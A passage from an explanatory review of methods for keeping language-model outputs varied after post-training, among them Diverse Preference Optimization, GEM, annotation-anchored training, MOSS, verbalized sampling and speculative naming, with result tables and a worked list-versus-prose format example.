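DPO usually learns from a high-scoring answer paired with a low-scoring one, regardless of how often the model already writes each. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change how the trainer chooses the pairs:

1. Sample a pool of answers to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Form one group from the answers near the top of the score range and another from those near the bottom.
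3. Accept the rarest answer in the top group and reject the most common one in the bottom group.
4. Train on this pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

The developer decides how wide a range of scores each group covers. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, the best list scores 10 and a prose answer scores 9.5. Ordinary DPO picks the list as the preferred answer. If each group covers a tenth of the range, Diverse Preference Optimization can pick the prose answer instead, because it is rarer and scores within one point of the list. The developer can measure rarity by the model's own probabilities, by how often particular words appear, or by using an AI judge.

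Lanchantin and colleagues first asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Before further training, the model chose the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. The researchers measured variety by counting the distinct names, places and jobs among 10,000 invented people. Their method increased variety by up to 30% over the original model and up to 45.6% over DPO. In a second experiment, models suggested five keywords for a story with a given title. Variety rose by 74.6%, with win rates similar to those of standard methods.

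In the first experiment, every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward, so most rejected answers were rejected only because they contained common names, places or jobs. Rejecting common answers is reasonable for names, because many others are available, but it could overcorrect when there are only two formats. If lists and prose are equally good and 80% of answers are lists, almost every pair will accept prose and reject a list. Training for long enough on a fixed set of such pairs would drive the share of lists towards zero.

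Online training, which draws new answers from the current model at every step, should prevent this, because training favours lists once they become rarer. In the experiment with invented people, online training produced up to 9% more variety than training on a fixed set.

### A fine-tuning loss that stops short of the data

The company could also preserve variety in the model's prose earlier, during instruction tuning. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that cross-entropy narrows a model because it lowers the probability of every token except the one in the example. If the data contain "I like coffee", training makes "tea" less likely, although it would also be a sensible ending. The argument is strongest when each prompt has only one answer in the data. When a prompt has many answers, cross-entropy trains the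 model to match their proportions in the data, as shown earlier.

Their method, GEM, changes how much each competing token loses. Under cross-entropy, a token's score falls in proportion to its probability. GEM first raises the probabilities to the power 1/β and rescales them, so that the strongest competitor takes most of the reduction and rare tokens lose little. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty, and Li and colleagues set it to 0.7. Training settles when the sharpened probabilities match the data, which leaves the model's own probabilities flatter:

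model's probability ∝ (data's probability)^0.7

For the company's file, GEM's target is 72.5% lists instead of 80%, with a collision ratio of 0.88. GEM increases rarer behaviour proportionally more, whether or not it is good, so a mistake made in 2% of the examples would turn up in about 6% of the model's answers.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with both losses. The entropy of its predictions was 0.42 after ordinary training and 0.76 after GEM, while the quality of single answers hardly changed. The benefit appeared when the models could try several times:

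| Test | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat score, one answer | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| Programming score, one answer | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| Programming problems solved at least once in 100 attempts | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| Average fall on six general benchmarks after fine-tuning | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |

When a reward model chose the best of 32 chat answers, GEM's win rate against GPT-4 was 3.1 points higher than ordinary training's. Users who see only one answer don't benefit from this selection, but GEM's smaller drop in general benchmark scores would still help them.

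### Labels that separate choosing a style from using it

Another approach teaches a model how to write in each style, but not how often to use it. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this for the content of stories. The paper first compares pretrained and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Larger pretrained models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. In further tests, models that fitted the fine-tuning data more closely had less variety, so better imitation doesn't help if the examples are too narrow.

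Their method splits the probability of an answer into two parts:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(label | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, label)

The sum runs over the possible labels, and fine-tuning should change only the second factor. Training works as follows:

- **Pretraining:** another language model adds short tags to each passage, such as its topic, location and characters. The new model learns to predict the tags and then the passage.
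- **Fine-tuning:** every example answer also has tags, but the loss ignores almost all of them. The model learns to write a good answer for given tags, not which tags are common in the examples.
- **Use:** the model writes its own tags and then an answer that fits them. The user sees only the answer.

Springer and colleagues trained models of three sizes this way and asked each for stories beginning "Once upon a time". An AI judge labelled features such as the main character's name, the genre and the setting, and the researchers calculated the entropy of those labels.

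| Parameters | Standard pretrained model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Annotation-anchored training | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper's headline result, a sixfold reduction in collapse, comes from the largest model. That model averaged 62.3% accuracy on reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 62.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, so the added variety came with almost no loss of accuracy.

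The tags have to be present from the start of pretraining. When the researchers used them only in fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06. When the fully trained 2.5-billion-parameter model wrote stories without first choosing tags, its score fell from 8.30 to 7.01. A company that has already pretrained its model therefore can't easily add this method. The tags also take up part of the training text.

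In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, the output was more varied when the examples were more varied. With the tags, the variety of the output depended much less on the examples, and hardly at all when the researchers varied the stories' personas instead of their topics.

These tags described content but not surface form, so on their own they wouldn't protect prose. Suppose the company added a tag for format, and 30% of answers in the pretraining text were lists. Its 80/20 file would teach the model to write better lists and better prose, but the model would still choose lists about 30% of the time. The method replaces the mix of formats used by the company's writers with the mix in the pretraining text, which may suit readers no better.

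A robot's operator can choose the behaviour directly. In MOSS, Ma and colleagues label each demonstration, for example as pushing a cube round its left or right side. MOSS then draws a flow policy's starting noise from a different region for each label. A second network estimates how much the behaviours differ at each moment. The regions move apart when the behaviours differ and overlap when they are the same, so the robot can use what it learns about the common parts for both behaviours.

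In the simulated tests with a 10/90 split, MOSS also needed less exposure to the ten rare demonstrations than a policy trained on those ten alone.

The real-robot tests used roughly equal numbers of demonstrations and compared MOSS with a policy that received the label as an ordinary input. The table shows how often the robot succeeded using the requested behaviour, with 20 attempts per request.

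| Task | Label as an input: first / second behaviour | MOSS: first / second behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the left or right cup | 15% / 85% | 95% / 100% |
| Pick up the radish or the corn first | 0% / 60% | 80% / 65% |
| Open the lower or upper drawer | 85% / 0% | 90% / 75% |

A label isn't enough if the policy learns to ignore it. Ma and colleagues point out that a policy can learn shortcuts from the camera image to an action and bypass a weaker signal. In simulation, the ordinary label worked nearly as well as MOSS, and slightly better on one task. MOSS also requires someone to list and label the behaviours before training, which is easier for a task with two cups than for all the ways of writing an answer.

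### Asking for several answers at once

Most users can't retrain a chatbot, but they can change the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for several answers with their probabilities, for instance five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. A model that always tells the same joke when asked for one has to produce others when asked for five. This method fits the earlier tests, in which GPT-4o described distributions much better than it sampled from them.

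In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request. It did not reduce safety or factual accuracy, and more capable models benefited more.

Asking for probabilities may matter less than asking for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions. The table shows the percentage of valid answers each model found when allowed up to 100 answers.

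| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| The same request with probabilities | 87.2% | 93.8% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 77.6% | 89.3% |

This result is consistent with the gains in creative writing, which were measured against prompts that asked for one answer. It suggests that a user who wants variety can get much of it by asking for a set of answers.

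Springer and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to brainstorm first or to write several different stories in one reply. With either prompt, the models' output was still less varied than that of their pretrained versions.

### Banning names and tracking them

A prompt can also forbid whatever a model overuses. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested this with character names in 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. They measured repetition as the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name. That probability averaged 7.3% without intervention.

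Telling the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Giving each model a list of its 20 most common names to avoid nearly eliminated repetition of those names, but the models began repeating new ones. Gemma, for example, named 44 characters Hemlock. Total repetition still fell to about 1.6%, so most of it disappeared instead of moving to new names.

Another drawback of the bans was that the share of names found in official registers of real first names fell from 52% to 20% in the English stories and from 43% to 9% in the German stories. Llama 3.3 had rarely named its characters before the ban, but with the ban in place it named 78 of them Zorvath.

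The researchers' own method, speculative naming, keeps count as the stories accumulate:

1. The model writes a story with placeholders instead of names.
2. It proposes five sets of names, each with a probability, as in verbalized sampling.
3. A program looks up how common each name was in the model's earlier stories and in the current run, and uses the higher figure as the name's score.
4. The program chooses a set, inserts the names and updates its count.

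One version chooses a set at random, with each set's chance proportional to its stated probability times exp(−λs), where s is the total score of its names. Suppose two sets have stated probabilities of 60% and 40% and total scores of 0.2 and 0.02. At λ = 10, the program picks the second set 80% of the time. A stricter version rejects any set containing a name with a score of 0.02 or more and takes the most probable set that remains.

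The strict version reduced repetition by 95%, to 0.4%. The same procedure without the count reduced it by 89%, so most of the improvement came from asking for several sets of names separately from the story. Adding the count removed about half of the remaining repetition. The registers contained 44% of the names in English and 42% in German. The full method used 3.3 times as many tokens as writing a story normally.

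Readers didn't clearly notice an improvement. Three people, including the paper's first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. They found the strict version's names more natural than the originals in six of the eight comparisons that had a winner, and rated four more as ties. For creativity, they preferred the original stories in seven of ten comparisons. Neither result was statistically significant. The method also changes only the names, so the plots can remain just as similar.

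A rule designed for thousands of names can fail when there are only two formats. Suppose the company's chatbot wrote a list and a prose version of each answer, and the strict program chose between them. Both formats are well above the 2% limit, so the program would select the one with the lower score. The score for lists never falls below their original 80%, so the program would choose prose until prose reached 80%, and the chatbot would then favor prose as heavily as it had favored lists.

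### Which split each method aims for

The methods differ in how much variety they aim for. The table compares them for a chatbot trained on the company's 80/20 file, assuming that raters like both formats equally and that training reaches its target.

| Method | Target share of lists |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF or DPO | 80% |
| GEM in place of ordinary fine-tuning | 72.5% |
| Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 and β = 0.1 | 53% |
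| Preference matching or MARA | 50% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization, online | About 50% |
| Annotation-anchored training with a format tag | The share in the pretraining text |
| Labels chosen by an operator, as in MOSS | Whatever the operator sets |
| Strict speculative rule applied to format | 20% |

None of these targets comes from asking readers what mixture they want. A company that tests its chatbot only with a measure of variety would rate the 50/50 models highest, even if most of its readers wanted lists for recipes and prose for advice. The company would also give the same rating to a model that chose the format at random and one that matched the format to the question.

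The same problem arises for the readers in the earlier example whose software reads answers aloud. They need prose every time, so a chatbot that writes prose at random half the time fails them the other half. An entropy term can't correct this because it contains no information about who is asking. The user or the company can instead set a format label, which works if the model has learned to follow it.
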